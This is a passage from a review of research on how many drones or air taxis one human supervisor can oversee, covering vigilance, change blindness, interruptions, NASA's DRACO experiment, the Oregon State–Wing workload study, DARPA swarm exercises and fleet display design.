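Shillig and colleagues had expected a limit of five to seven objects but concluded that the real capacity was much lower, mainly because the median time rose by two thirds between two drones and three. The data are too limited to support this conclusion, since no difference between fleet sizes was statistically significant and the median with four drones was nearly as short as with two. The researchers also point to a growing spread in the times, but the spread with two drones, which they attribute to too little training, was almost as wide as with seven. Since the number of drones rose as the session went on,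 practice may have hidden some of the effect of fleet size.

The pilots' eye movements are more informative than how long they took. When pilots clearly knew where a drone was, they looked close to it almost immediately. When they were less certain, they often looked first at a different drone, usually one they had just dealt with, and then at the right one. When they were even less certain, they looked from symbol to symbol. Half a second of searching hardly matters when supervising aircraft over a city, but a supervisor who confuses two aircraft could send an instruction to the wrong one.

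Experienced operators expect monitoring to become harder as the fleet grows. Aerospace America reports on simulations by NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology in which operators said they could not monitor several vehicles at once. When shown still pictures of a display with ten aircraft, they expected their attention to suffer across the whole station. These are opinions, and the researchers did not measure how much anyone would miss. The operators suggested leaving more of the routine work to the automation, which would free their visual attention but lengthen the periods when nothing happens.

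### Long quiet periods

Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare events over a long time. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) distinguishes it from workload and from fatigue, a gradual loss of capacity. A supervisor can have little to do and still miss a warning in the third hour of a shift. Such lapses are hard to investigate because the logs record what the aircraft did and what the person clicked, but not where the person's attention was in the seconds before the lapse.

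*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) contrasts two views of what causes lapses in vigilance. Hancock blames the displays in typical laboratory tests, which bore people and take away their sense of control, and real workplaces need not share those features. Warm and his colleagues reply that automation turns an active operator into a monitor, which makes lapses more likely however good the display is. A better station could largely solve the problem for air taxis if Hancock is right, but on Warm's view every task the aircraft takes over makes it worse. Warm's group found a vigilance problem in a study of military drones, though one such study can't show whether the display or the job caused it.

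People can also be distracted from a task without doing it badly. *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* describes a four-hour simulation in which people supervised several vehicles that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time and found it harder to stay attentive as the session went on, yet they generally reacted to events faster towards the end. The second-best performer was also often distracted, but returned to the task at regular intervals.

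That habit works if a problem can wait for the next look or an alarm announces it. It would be risky if an air taxi developed a fault that the software did not recognise. Because air taxi flights are so short, their supervisors will probably have shorter quiet periods than the people in that experiment. The quiet hours would come early and late in the day, when few people fly. But frequent routine work may keep supervisors awake without making them better at spotting a fault they have never seen before.

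### Changes that happen while one looks away

A symbol that changes in plain view usually attracts the eye. If it changes while the supervisor blinks or looks at another screen, nothing draws attention to the change. The supervisor sees only the new state, which may look as normal as the old one. Psychologists call this failure to notice a change "change blindness."

An air taxi's destination might change to another vertiport while its supervisor is talking to a controller about a different aircraft. When the supervisor looks back, the map shows the air taxi flying steadily towards a valid destination. Nothing on the screen is wrong, so the supervisor can detect the change only by remembering the earlier destination.

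Chancey and Politowicz cite examples from outside the laboratory, including pilots who missed a change in the flight mode light. They also summarise two experiments with several vehicles, where the results were less clear. In the first, participants overlooked changes, but this had no significant effect on how accurately they answered questions about the situation. In the second, detection of changes and accuracy followed a similar pattern, again without statistical significance. One possible reason is that such questions, asked while the simulation is paused, are mostly about the present, so people may answer them well despite having missed changes. For example, a person who has just glanced at an aircraft can give its altitude correctly without knowing that it was supposed to be somewhere else.

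### Relying on the automation

A supervisor of several aircraft has to rely on their automation, since nobody could check everything it does. Over-reliance means checking less than the automation's error rate warrants. It develops easily because checking almost never turns up an error. If one proposed diversion in 200 is wrong, a supervisor who approves them all without reading them will be right 199 times, and in those cases nothing distinguishes the supervisor from a careful colleague. People in Dunlap's combat drone experiments came to approve bad proposals in this way. Extra aircraft make the problem worse because they bring more proposals and leave less time for each.

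Even a more careful supervisor can lose track of an aircraft because the automation is flying it. A pilot who flies into a headwind adds power to recover speed, so when the battery drains too fast a few minutes later, the pilot already knows why. An air taxi makes those adjustments itself, so its supervisor sees a low battery reading and has to work out the cause. Researchers describe such a supervisor as out of the loop. Checking more often would catch the low reading sooner, but would not give the supervisor the understanding that a pilot gains by flying.

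The nearest comparison in air traffic control is the remote tower, where controllers watch an airport on screens from another location. Aich and colleagues conclude that controllers in these towers risk underload and falling out of the loop, and that existing monitoring methods do not properly address these risks. They describe this as a pattern in the literature, not a confirmed effect. Six of the 34 studies they reviewed concerned remote towers, and none concerned urban air mobility.

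### Too much to do and too little

Overload and underload both lower situation awareness, but in different ways. An overloaded supervisor skips some aircraft in the scan and so loses the first level of awareness, perception, for those aircraft. The supervisor may also lack the time to connect a battery reading with the wind, or to think ahead, for the aircraft still in view. An underloaded supervisor has the time and the information, but their attention has drifted, and they may look at the right part of the screen without taking anything in.

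Overload and boredom can look the same from outside, since the supervisor answers late in either case. But an overloaded person needs fewer aircraft or fewer tasks, whereas a bored one may need more to do. Aich and colleagues find that current systems for monitoring controllers cannot reliably tell the two states apart. Reported accuracy ranged from 64% to 100% among the models they reviewed that classify a controller's state from brain activity, eye movements or similar signals. However, most of the models had been tested on the same people whose data trained them, and none that predicts vigilance had been shown to work on live shifts. A manager who acted on a wrong classification might give another aircraft to someone who was already overwhelmed.

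Workload scores can also mislead, because workload can be low even when situation awareness has fallen. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) reports an Oregon State University study of pilots from the drone delivery company Wing. When the pilots handled two encounters with other air traffic, their overall workload was the lowest of any condition, but their situation awareness fell. They looked mainly at the relevant parts of the traffic display and interacted with the system less. A plausible explanation is that they concentrated on the conflict and paid less attention to everything else, which reduced both their workload and their knowledge of the fleet.

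The number of aircraft an operator was watching earlier can also affect how demanding the current number feels. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Viewers were less accurate when the number of drones had risen by eight since the previous clip than when it had stayed the same, and more accurate when it had fallen by eight. Changes of two or four made little consistent difference to accuracy, but after small reductions people tended to rate their workload higher than if the number had not changed.

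If that carried over to air taxis, taking one aircraft from a busy supervisor would at first help less than one would expect from the new ratio. But the experiment was very different from the job, since the viewers were not trained operators and had no aircraft to command. The researchers also note that software could often flag a lost drone.

### Coming back after an interruption

Helping one aircraft interrupts a supervisor's watch over the others. The usual explanation of the effects is Altmann and Trafton's memory-for-goals model. In this model, supervisors keep the fleet's state in mind by going over it as they watch. They can't do this during an interruption, so the memory fades. Afterwards, cues on the screen bring back some of what they knew and had planned to do.

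Suppose a supervisor notices that one air taxi is using more energy than forecast and plans to check it at the next waypoint. Then a second aircraft needs a new landing site, and finding one takes 40 seconds. When the supervisor returns to the first aircraft, it has passed the waypoint. Its battery reading is on the screen, but the comparison with the forecast and the plan to check it were only in the supervisor's memory. The supervisor has to reconstruct both and find out what changed in the meantime. In *Getting Back Up to Speed*, St. John and Smallman (2006) connect noticing what changed with change blindness and note that people are poor at it.

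Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Situation awareness recovery*, tested the effect of interruptions in two experiments. In the first, students watched short videos of someone supervising vehicles. The experimenters interrupted some of the students, then gave everyone a questionnaire about the situation. According to Chancey and Politowicz, the interrupted students scored significantly lower on understanding what was going on, the second level of situation awareness, but not on perception, the first level.

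Such a person could report where each vehicle was and still not know which one was heading for trouble. That may be because understanding depends on how several facts fit together, so losing one of them is enough to spoil it. But interruptions may impair perception too. Chancey and Politowicz also cite a 2019 experiment by Perry and Scerbo in which students noticed more changes when nobody interrupted them.

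In Gartenberg's second experiment, participants guided vehicles to targets themselves, and the interruption was a visual search task in another panel. While recovering from it, they looked at more objects, for a shorter time each, and often went back to objects they had already seen. They also took longer to resume the task. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Situation awareness reacquisition in a supervisory control task*, Gartenberg, McCurry and Trafton had found characteristic eye movements after a brief extra task that was part of the mission. Work within the job can therefore also be an interruption, and an air taxi supervisor would presumably have to recover in the same way each time an aircraft needed more than a moment's help.

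Software that supports awareness in general does not necessarily help people recover faster from an interruption. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) tested two aids in a simulation of naval decisions, one that showed how events unfolded over time and one that listed recent changes. Both had helped people in earlier tests, but here they slowed recovery, and people returning to the task had an extra display to read.

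### NASA's DRACO experiment

Chancey and Politowicz designed their experiment, DRACO (Distracted Remote-operators in Autonomous Concepts of Operation), to measure these effects using recorded eVTOL flights. They planned to test 30 people with either a pilot's licence or a US small-drone certificate and experience of flying drones. They calculated that 25 participants would give them about an 80% chance of detecting a 15% difference in situation awareness.

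Participants watch the recordings on the display of a NASA ground control station. They cannot command the aircraft, but they are supposed to stay ready to act, as a supervisor would. A memory task interrupts them at intervals. A stimulus appears in one position after another, and participants judge whether each position matches the one from three steps earlier. Keeping three positions in mind and constantly updating them leaves little capacity for going over what the aircraft were doing.

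The interruptions are short or long, and frequent or infrequent, which makes four conditions. A fifth has no interruptions. The design pairs each condition with two aircraft and with four. Each recording lasts ten minutes, and pauses for questions bring the trial to about 13 and a half minutes. Participants state how confident they are in each answer, so the researchers can find people who are wrong without knowing it. An eye tracker records where participants look.

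Chancey and Politowicz made four predictions:

- Longer interruptions will make answers about the basic facts less accurate, though less so for people who understand the system well.
- Longer interruptions will also harm understanding, with the same exception.
- More frequent interruptions will lower all three levels of situation awareness, including foresight.
- People will perceive and understand less with four aircraft than with two.

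The DRACO team had tested eight people by October 2024 and expected to begin submitting papers in March 2025. They do not appear to have published any results, so DRACO cannot yet support any claim about how many aircraft a person can follow.

The design is well suited to studying how memory for a fleet fades, because it controls the length and frequency of the interruptions separately. It is less suited to showing how a supervisor would cope on a real shift, because participants never have to act on what they know and the interrupting task has nothing to do with aircraft. Dealing with one air taxi might disrupt memory of the others less than this task does, because they all share the same map and weather, or more, because the supervisor could mix them up as the Munich pilots did.

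### Whether experience protects

Mica Endsley has argued that experts depend less on this fragile kind of memory because they have mental models, or internal accounts of how a system works and what usually happens next, and can recognise a familiar situation from a few cues. An experienced supervisor who returns to an air taxi halfway down its approach can infer its speed, height and next move without having remembered them. If so, an interruption should disrupt an expert's work much less than a student's.

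Some evidence fits this. Chancey and Politowicz list several experiments in which interruptions reduced students' awareness. In an experiment with expert operators of several vehicles, those who paid more attention to a chat window performed worse, but their answers about the situation were not significantly less accurate. Shillig and colleagues cite research, including work on chess, in which experts' memory for positions depended on a meaningful context. According to Aptima, Wing's pilots had very good situation awareness overall, and it was much the same whether they were responsible for 10 drone bases or 24. None of this evidence tests the idea directly by giving experts and novices the same interruptions. DRACO comes closer, because it measures each participant's mental model. Participants rate how closely pairs of concepts are related, and software turns the ratings into a network that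 the researchers can compare with another network.

For air taxis, it is also unclear who the experts would be. Neogi and colleagues note that overseeing several aircraft differs from both piloting and dispatching. A retired airline captain has an excellent mental model of one aircraft but perhaps none of how a delay at one vertiport spreads through a fleet. The first supervisors will have to learn how delays spread on the job or in a simulator.

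A narrower limit to the argument would remain even after years of practice, because recognition works for typical events, as Chancey and Politowicz acknowledge, and a rare failure may match no pattern the expert knows, or match the wrong one. Suppose two of a supervisor's three air taxis drift slightly to one side of their routes. An experienced supervisor has often seen gusts between tall buildings cause this, so they treat the drifts as two separate, minor events. If the real cause is a faulty map update installed on all three aircraft, the third is also unsafe, although it looks normal.

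Biltekoff, Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *System-Wide Error Attribution in Multi-Vehicle Operations*, discuss two opposite mistakes. A supervisor may blame one component for a fault that the whole fleet shares, which leaves unsafe aircraft flying, or blame the fleet for a single bad component, which grounds sound aircraft and means paying for needless inspections. Their account is theoretical and includes no estimate of how often people would make either mistake. A strong mental model might make the first mistake more likely, because a familiar explanation comes to mind quickly and the expert stops looking for another. A novice has no such explanation ready, but has few alternatives to consider. Simulator training can teach supervisors to recognise a bad map update, but only if somebody has thought to include one.

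## Whether the number of aircraft or the task sets the limit

Fan-out and queueing models both limit the number of aircraft, but researchers disagree about whether that is the right thing to limit. One side holds that a supervisor's performance falls as the fleet grows. The inspection pilots in *FleetScape*, who knew much less about ten drones than about five, fit this view. NASA was similarly cautious. According to *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018), NASA's first research on detect and avoid (the sensors, alerts and guidance that keep an uncrewed aircraft clear of other traffic) assumed no more than one aircraft per pilot. Rorie and colleagues expected pilots with several aircraft to need new requirements for these systems.

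The other view is that the number of aircraft hardly matters when automation is reliable, and that whether a supervisor gets tired or overloaded depends on how often something needs a person, how much talking the job involves, and how large and varied the area is. Hunt and colleagues come close to this view when they call it impractical to define a universal swarm size, because the limit varies so much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour. The main evidence for this view is the Oregon State University study of Wing's delivery pilots.

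### Wing's pilots with 30 drones and with 76

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested seven of Wing's pilots at a company training facility but excluded one whose simulator had the wrong settings. The other six had been in the job for one month to four and a half years, and three also held a conventional pilot's licence.

Each pilot supervised simulated deliveries in a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas–Fort Worth during two one-hour trials on the same day. The drones took orders, flew and landed without help. One of the pilot's two screens showed Wing's delivery software and the airport weather report as a line of coded text. The other showed a chat window and nearby crewed aircraft, using the positions they broadcast. The pilot's only real control was a pause, which stops new departures while drones already in the air finish their deliveries and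 return. Wing's pilots can also order drones to land immediately, but they rarely do, and the researchers left that option out.

In the first trial, three pilots supervised drones flying from 10 bases, which Wing calls nests, and the other three supervised drones flying from 24. In the second trial, all six pilots had 24 nests and far more drones. The researchers wanted 80 to 100 drones in the air, but the average was 90 in the first week of the study and 62 in the second. They could not find out why it dropped.

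Every trial had six ten-minute blocks in the same order. The first, third and fifth were routine. In the second, a crewed aircraft came near the delivery area, and in the fourth, two did. The researchers designed these encounters to make the pilot watch closely without giving a reason to pause. In the last block, the weather report changed to high winds or low cloud, and the pilot was supposed to pause for the rest of the trial.

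The pilots wore a chest strap, eye-tracking glasses, a microphone and armbands that recorded muscle activity. Software combined the recordings into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, where below 20 counts as underload and 60 or more as overload. The pilots also rated their own workload twice in each block and answered three questions about the situation. The table compares their results with the workload that the researchers' computer model of the job predicted.

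| | 10 nests, 27 drones | 24 nests, 31 drones | 24 nests, 76 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload in the pilots' own ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Workload predicted by the model | 77.8 | 77.8 | 91.8 |

The eye-tracking data may explain why the extra drones made so little difference. When pilots were looking at a display, they spent 71% of the time on the crewed traffic and only 24% on Wing's own software. With the larger fleet, the traffic display's share of all glances rose from 44% to 54%, and the share for Wing's software fell slightly. Pilots looked at Wing's software for an average of about 24 seconds per drone in the first hour and less than 8 seconds per drone in the second. They were evidently watching mostly for other people's aircraft rather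 than following each drone, and the number of those aircraft over Dallas does not increase when Wing flies 76 drones instead of 30.

### A formula in which workload grows slowly

The researchers built their model of the job with IMPRINT Pro, a tool that predicts workload from a list of tasks. The standard tool adds the same amount of workload for every new aircraft, which Adams and colleagues considered unrealistic for Wing's drones. They replaced that rule with a logarithmic one:

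w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload of monitoring n aircraft, a is the workload of monitoring one, and ln is the natural logarithm. The rate r determines how quickly workload grows. The researchers set it at 0.5, drawing on Adams's earlier work with military robot swarms and on Adams, Uriarte and colleagues (2022), in *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For 30 and 76 aircraft the formula gives:

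30 aircraft: w = a(1 + 0.5 × 3.40) = 2.70a

76 aircraft: w = a(1 + 0.5 × 4.33) = 3.17a

The workload therefore rises by only 17% with two and a half times as many aircraft. Each doubling of the number of aircraft adds about 0.35a, so going from one aircraft to two adds as much workload as going from 38 to 76.

The formula is based on visual search. Adams and colleagues assume that people scan a large group more efficiently than they would scan its members separately, and that workload rises in proportion to search time. That is plausible for someone checking a map for anything unusual, but it does not fit work that each additional aircraft creates, such as radio calls. In the queueing model of air taxi radio calls, going from 4 aircraft to 12 nearly tripled the share of the supervisor's time spent on the radio, whereas the formula would give an increase of 32%.

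Even with the gentler formula, the model predicted overload for both fleet sizes, at about 78 and 92. For the double encounter with the larger fleet, it predicted 119 because it treated the two approaching aircraft as separate jobs, but the workload measured by the sensors was 27. Measured workload also rose by less than 1% between the smaller fleets and the larger one, which would put r near 0.01 instead of 0.5. Adams and colleagues attribute the errors to the modelling tool and the lack of accurate models for this kind of operation. An air taxi company would be unwise to plan a fleet with r = 0.5, since that value didn't fit the pilots it was meant to describe. But the model's overestimates don't prove that the number of aircraft is irrelevant.

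### How much six pilots can settle

Adams and colleagues' study is too weak to support their claim that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse, mainly because every pilot supervised the larger fleet second. Pilots said the first hour felt harder because they did not know what to expect, and in both hours their measured workload tended to fall from one routine block to the next. They rated their workload lower with 76 drones than with about 30. Extra drones can hardly have made the job easier, so practice probably lowered the ratings and could have hidden an increase caused by the larger fleet. The researchers could have separated the two effects by giving half the pilots the larger fleet first.

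The second trial allows a partial check, because the number of drones happened to differ between its two weeks. Pilots with about 90 drones had much the same workload as pilots with about 62. This supports Adams and colleagues, but each group had only a handful of people.

The researchers also treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that there was none. To show that fleet size makes no practical difference, they would have had to decide how large a difference would matter and then test whether the data ruled it out. They tested only whether a difference existed. They calculated that six pilots gave them an 89% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. During the double encounter, workload did rise slightly but reliably with the larger fleet, mostly in the later minutes. This effect accounted for only about 2% of the variation, but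 it appeared in the trial's most complicated traffic and in the direction the older theory predicts.

A pilot with only a vague idea of the traffic could have scored well on the questions about the situation, so high scores are weaker evidence of awareness than they seem. Of the three questions, one asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status in the next few minutes, and another asked whether the pilot expected its operability to change in that time. The right answer to both was nearly always no. The third asked which aircraft was behaving most erratically, and in the routine blocks the researchers accepted any aircraft on the display as correct.

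The weather change was the only event that required the pilots to act. In the first trial, the wind rose from 12 knots to 22, which changed only a few characters in the weather report. About two minutes later, four of the six pilots had not paused deliveries. Three still hadn't after more than five and a half minutes. The researchers partly attribute this to their briefings, because they had not told the first two pilots when to expect an update. Results improved in the second trial, when everyone had seen a weather change before.

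Most of these delays occurred with the smaller fleets, so they don't count against what Adams and colleagues concluded about the number of aircraft. But they weaken the conclusion that the pilots performed well throughout, because pilots with a comfortable workload took minutes to act on a line of text that had changed silently. This is a typical kind of change for people to miss through change blindness.

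This result is also to be expected even if fleet size matters a great deal elsewhere, because all the events came from outside the fleet and no drone was supposed to malfunction. A pilot who noticed bad weather could pause all the drones at once, which takes the same effort for 76 as for 30. The study shows that trained pilots can watch over a large delivery fleet for an hour without overload while the drones work properly, but it did not test what happens when individual drones need help.

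### The case for the task

The study's argument is stronger than its statistics. Adams and colleagues trace the older theory to research from the early 2010s on ground robots, which needed far more help than a Wing drone. Wing's drones handle most unexpected events without a person, so an extra drone adds almost nothing to the pilot's work. The researchers also criticize many earlier experiments, with some justification, for using simplified tasks and relying on questionnaires. Their own study used working pilots, Wing's real software and body sensors.

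The researchers planned this study as a baseline and chose factors they expected to have little effect. A second phase is to vary factors they expect to matter more, such as the size of the area, the density of drones and how much the geography varies within the area. There was a hint of this in the first phase, where pilots with 24 nests clicked and zoomed almost twice as much as those with 10, although they had nearly the same number of drones and no more workload. But each group had only three people, and individuals varied very widely in how much they used the mouse. Results from the second phase do not appear to be out yet.

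A later Oregon State University simulation supports the same conclusion. *Drones for disaster response* describes certified pilots who each supervised four large uncrewed aircraft fighting a wildfire. A coordinator called the air boss gave spoken instructions for each aircraft. The pilot had to find the aircraft, give the command and confirm it over the radio, while listening to other crews and keeping clear of their aircraft. The pilots managed four aircraft even in complex situations, but their performance deteriorated when they had to avoid other traffic, especially when two aircraft arrived at the same time from distant places.

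Four aircraft in one job caused trouble that 76 did not cause in another, which is good evidence that a ratio means little without a description of the job. The number may still matter within a job. Every pilot in the wildfire simulation had four aircraft, and eight might have been much worse.

According to the m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025), which Aptima compiled, Adams compared three uses of drones and concluded that communication requirements, more than the number of aircraft, drove changes in workload and performance. The comparison is suggestive, but jobs such as parcel delivery and firefighting also differ in airspace, urgency and how much the aircraft do by themselves. Isolating the effect of communication would take an experiment that varied only the amount of communication. ASSURE, an FAA-funded research alliance, still lists the effects of communication reliability,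 airspace, aircraft type and the mix of tasks as research gaps.

### Ordering tactics instead of steering vehicles

Military researchers have reached the highest numbers by having one person command a swarm as a unit. The field studies with 100 robots that *GURU* mentions were part of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and took place in mock towns where soldiers train for urban combat. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on one team's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

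The swarm commander saw a model of the town through a virtual reality headset. The team planned each mission in phases beforehand, and the commander signaled the start of each phase. To react to something new, the commander ordered a tactic, for example by pointing at a building and asking for surveillance. Software then chose nearby drones with suitable cameras, and each drone planned its own route. When a drone's battery ran low, it flew home and another could take its place. The order was as easy to give for fifty drones as for five. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback, who picks a play and adjusts it slightly.

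The researchers estimated workload every five seconds with an earlier version of the method they later used at Wing. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, were in the overload range. The average estimate was 47, far above the 29 at Wing, so the method can detect a harder job.

Overload did not rise with the size of the swarm. When important visitors came one day, the commander had to launch everything at once and keep as many vehicles moving as possible. During the first 35 minutes, while the visitors watched, the commander deployed 74 different vehicles and 16% of the workload estimates were in the overload range. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles and the commander deployed 103, but the share of estimates in the overload range fell below 5%.

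The longest spell of overload in the exercise came the next day and lasted four and a quarter minutes. At the time, the swarm had only 30 vehicles, all simulated, and the mobile network linking the commander to the robots kept failing. The team's largest shift had 140 real vehicles in the launch area. Two commanders shared that shift, and the one the researchers measured was never overloaded.

The commanders' explanations fit this pattern. Both found the work harder when they had to choose individual vehicles, which one called tedious and error-prone. One felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose. At one point, this commander had to select only the simulated drones, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew. Both also mentioned the effort of talking to colleagues, particularly a colleague who switched quickly between asking questions and giving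 new orders. This is the most direct testimony for the claim that communication drives workload, though it comes from two people.

The 3% figure has a serious gap because the researchers could not measure visual workload. An eye tracker did not fit under the headset, so they filled in an average from a model of a different job. That average stays the same however many vehicles are on the display, so the estimate would not reflect any added difficulty of watching a larger swarm. Stress also raised the commanders' heart and breathing rates, which probably inflated the estimates on the visitors' day.

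Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so they were not ordinary users. They also had a crew that changed batteries, watched for danger, ran the software that assigned vehicles and told the commander what to do next. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the work into five roles. Its commander set the objectives and the plan, but a separate operator directly commanded the swarm. "One person, 100 robots" therefore means that one person gives the orders while many others help.

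### How effort grows with the fleet

Distinguishing tasks by how their workload grows with the number of aircraft resolves much of the disagreement. A task's workload may stay constant, grow in proportion to the number of aircraft, or grow faster. The table gives an example of each.

| Work for the supervisor | 3 aircraft | 10 aircraft | 30 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the whole fleet | 1 action | 1 action | 1 action |
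| Answer one request from each aircraft | 3 answers | 10 answers | 30 answers |
| Check every pair of aircraft for conflicts | 3 checks | 45 checks | 435 checks |

Swarm designers aim to keep the user's effort constant as the number of robots grows, which they call scale invariance. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system in which the user gestures on a touchscreen to show how the robots should spread over an area. The system sends this target to every robot, and the user watches the swarm settle into it. The gestures take no longer for a hundred robots than for ten. Wing's pause button works on the same principle.

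The supervisor's effort grows in proportion to the number of aircraft when each one needs something separately, such as a clearance or a new landing site. It grows faster when aircraft get in each other's way, because n aircraft form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict. In OFFSET, launching many vehicles at once often left some blocked by others. The vehicles tried to resolve this autonomously, but the commander sometimes had to nudge one or give it a new order. Software can handle the conflicts between pairs, and a company that wants a large fleet has no real alternative.

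The way a supervisor's effort grows with the number of aircraft can change within seconds. An OFFSET commander could order a tactic for the whole swarm with the same effort whatever its size, but once the software's choice of vehicles became unreliable, the effort grew with every vehicle. Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need access to individual robots, for instance to diagnose a fault. More recently, *GURU* reported software that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft while a person sets the intent and can override it. This is progress on the work that doesn't grow with fleet size, but it leaves open what the person would do if five of the 200 aircraft needed separate decisions.

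Exceptions, the events that the automation cannot settle alone, usually add work in proportion to the number of aircraft. Suppose a delivery drone needs 30 seconds of attention once every ten hours. A fleet of 76 would take up less than four minutes of its supervisor's time each hour, and ten more drones would add only 30 seconds. An air taxi that needs six 20-second acts per half-hour flight, as in the earlier reading of Boeing's plan, takes four minutes of each hour, so fifteen of them would fill the hour. Adams and colleagues are right that exceptions matter more than numbers for the drone fleet, but for the air taxis the number of aircraft determines how many tasks there are.

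### Which premises hold for air taxis

Zipline's reported ratio is one supervisor to 24 aircraft, compared with the 1:3 planned for Boeing's air taxis. If the logarithmic formula held with r = 0.5, a supervisor with 24 aircraft would have only 67% more workload than one with three. Air taxi companies could then move some way towards Zipline's ratio with little extra workload, but only under conditions that hold for parcels and military robots and may not hold for passengers.

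When a Wing pilot pauses operations, the drones in the air still return to their nests on their own, and some parcels arrive late. An air taxi company can stop departures just as easily, but the aircraft already flying may all need new landing sites at once. All aircraft would be on the ground within about half an hour, and the supervisor would be busiest during that time.

Swarm commanders can also accept losing vehicles, whereas an air taxi's supervisor cannot abandon an aircraft with people in it. The OFFSET robots cost about $750 to $3,900 each. The exercise's simulated enemies disabled large numbers of them in every mission, and some of the older drones fell out of the sky on a windy day, but the missions continued. At the m:N Working Group's meeting, a US Army speaker said that the human's role depends on whether the army has to keep an aircraft or can abandon it.

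A swarm commander may ignore an aircraft with a serious problem, but an air taxi supervisor has to deal with it while the rest of the fleet flies on. The number of aircraft therefore matters more for air taxis, because a larger fleet is more likely to contain one in trouble. As an illustration, if each aircraft had a 1% chance of a serious problem in a given hour and problems were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 3% with three aircraft and 26% with thirty.

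Another difference is that the supervisor in Boeing's plan deals with air traffic controllers on every flight, whereas the Wing pilots had no radio calls to make in the trials. They also did not contact staff at the nests, though they normally would, and the little they said was mostly in answer to the researchers. If communication drives workload, as Adams argues, and every air taxi brings its own conversations, then her argument is a reason to limit the number of aircraft. It would favour larger fleets only if air traffic control agreed to handle most of these exchanges automatically. For now, the wildfire simulation, with four aircraft and spoken instructions for each, resembles the air taxi job more closely than Wing's study does.

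The last difference is that none of these experiments involved passengers. Boeing's hospitality staff should keep routine questions away from the supervisor, but if someone on board has a heart attack, the supervisor may have to send the aircraft to the vertiport closest to a hospital. Better automation will reduce the exceptions that aircraft cause, but not those caused by passengers falling ill, which will increase in proportion to the number of people flying under one supervisor.

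## Displays that show the state of a whole fleet

A supervisor can pause a whole fleet with one action but has to answer the aircraft's requests one by one. The display determines whether the supervisor can check the state of the whole fleet at once or only one aircraft at a time. Checking each aircraft for faults takes ten inspections in a fleet of ten, but if the display makes a faulty aircraft stand out, the supervisor can find it among ten almost as quickly as among three.

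A fleet display has to show the supervisor whether anything is wrong, which aircraft are affected, how urgent the problem is, and what they can do about it.

A supervisor would struggle to answer these questions from several single-aircraft displays side by side, even if each display were excellent. Suppose a supervisor has three screens, one for each air taxi, and battery warnings appear on two of them. Neither screen shows which battery will reach its reserve first, or that both aircraft are heading for the same landing pad. The supervisor has to read both screens, remember the figures and compare them. If all three aircraft were in one table, the supervisor could compare them by reading down a column.

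Boeing wants operators and vertiport managers to share a live picture of pad and gate reservations, traffic flow, weather, the radio spectrum reserved for data links, and cybersecurity warnings. The supervisor's station also has to show each aircraft's health, its energy reserve, the actual wind and whether the flight is keeping to its plan. The supervisor needs to see the shared information together with the data on each aircraft, because a closed pad affects only the aircraft due to land on it.

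In *Human-centered command and control of future autonomous systems*, Cook and Smallman expect supervisors to move from monitoring vehicles and sensors to monitoring the goals, tasks and status of missions, and argue that displays need redesigning to match. For an air taxi, the display could forecast that the aircraft will land two minutes late with its reserve intact, instead of showing separate readings for speed, wind and charge. The forecast gives supervisors the information they want but hides the calculation, so if they see only the forecast, they may not notice that the software is using an old wind report.

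### Five elements of a fleet display

Researchers' displays for drone fleets combine some or all of five elements. The first is a shared map, which lets the supervisor see that a storm lies across two routes or that three aircraft are converging on one vertiport. Flat maps show height poorly. Two air taxis may overlap on the map while one flies 1,000 feet above the other, and the supervisor has to look elsewhere for their altitudes unless the display prints them beside the symbols or adds a side view.

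Status strips give each aircraft one row, with items such as destination, landing time, expected battery level on arrival and data link always in the same place. An unusual value is easy to spot in a column of normal ones. A hundred rows do not fit on a screen, so the software has to sort them. Rows that keep moving are hard to find again, which is a good reason to sort them only when the supervisor asks.

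A timeline shows what will happen next and when. The supervisor might see that two landings and a call to a controller fall within the same minute, and slow one aircraft down. But in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, people with a similar aid perfected the future schedule and missed what was happening at the time.

An alert list collects the fleet's problems, and software can rank them by urgency so that the one that will do the most harm if left until later comes first. Problems can also be more urgent in combination. Xu and colleagues propose that a drone with both a low battery and no GPS position should take priority over drones in a less critical state.

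Detail on demand means the supervisor sees a summary of every aircraft and opens the full readings or camera view of just one, while the rest of the fleet has to remain visible. Early versions of the FleetScape display for inspection drones automatically centred on the selected drone, zoomed in and followed it. Pilots reached the drone faster but lost track of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues made the zoom gentler and put a marker above the selected drone.

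### NASA's MPATH ground control station

NASA's Langley Research Center built MPATH, a ground control station, to study remote operators, using small drones in place of air taxis. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, by Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, describes an early version and its first tests. The team started from QGroundControl, a widely used open-source program, and collected ideas for the new design through online contests.

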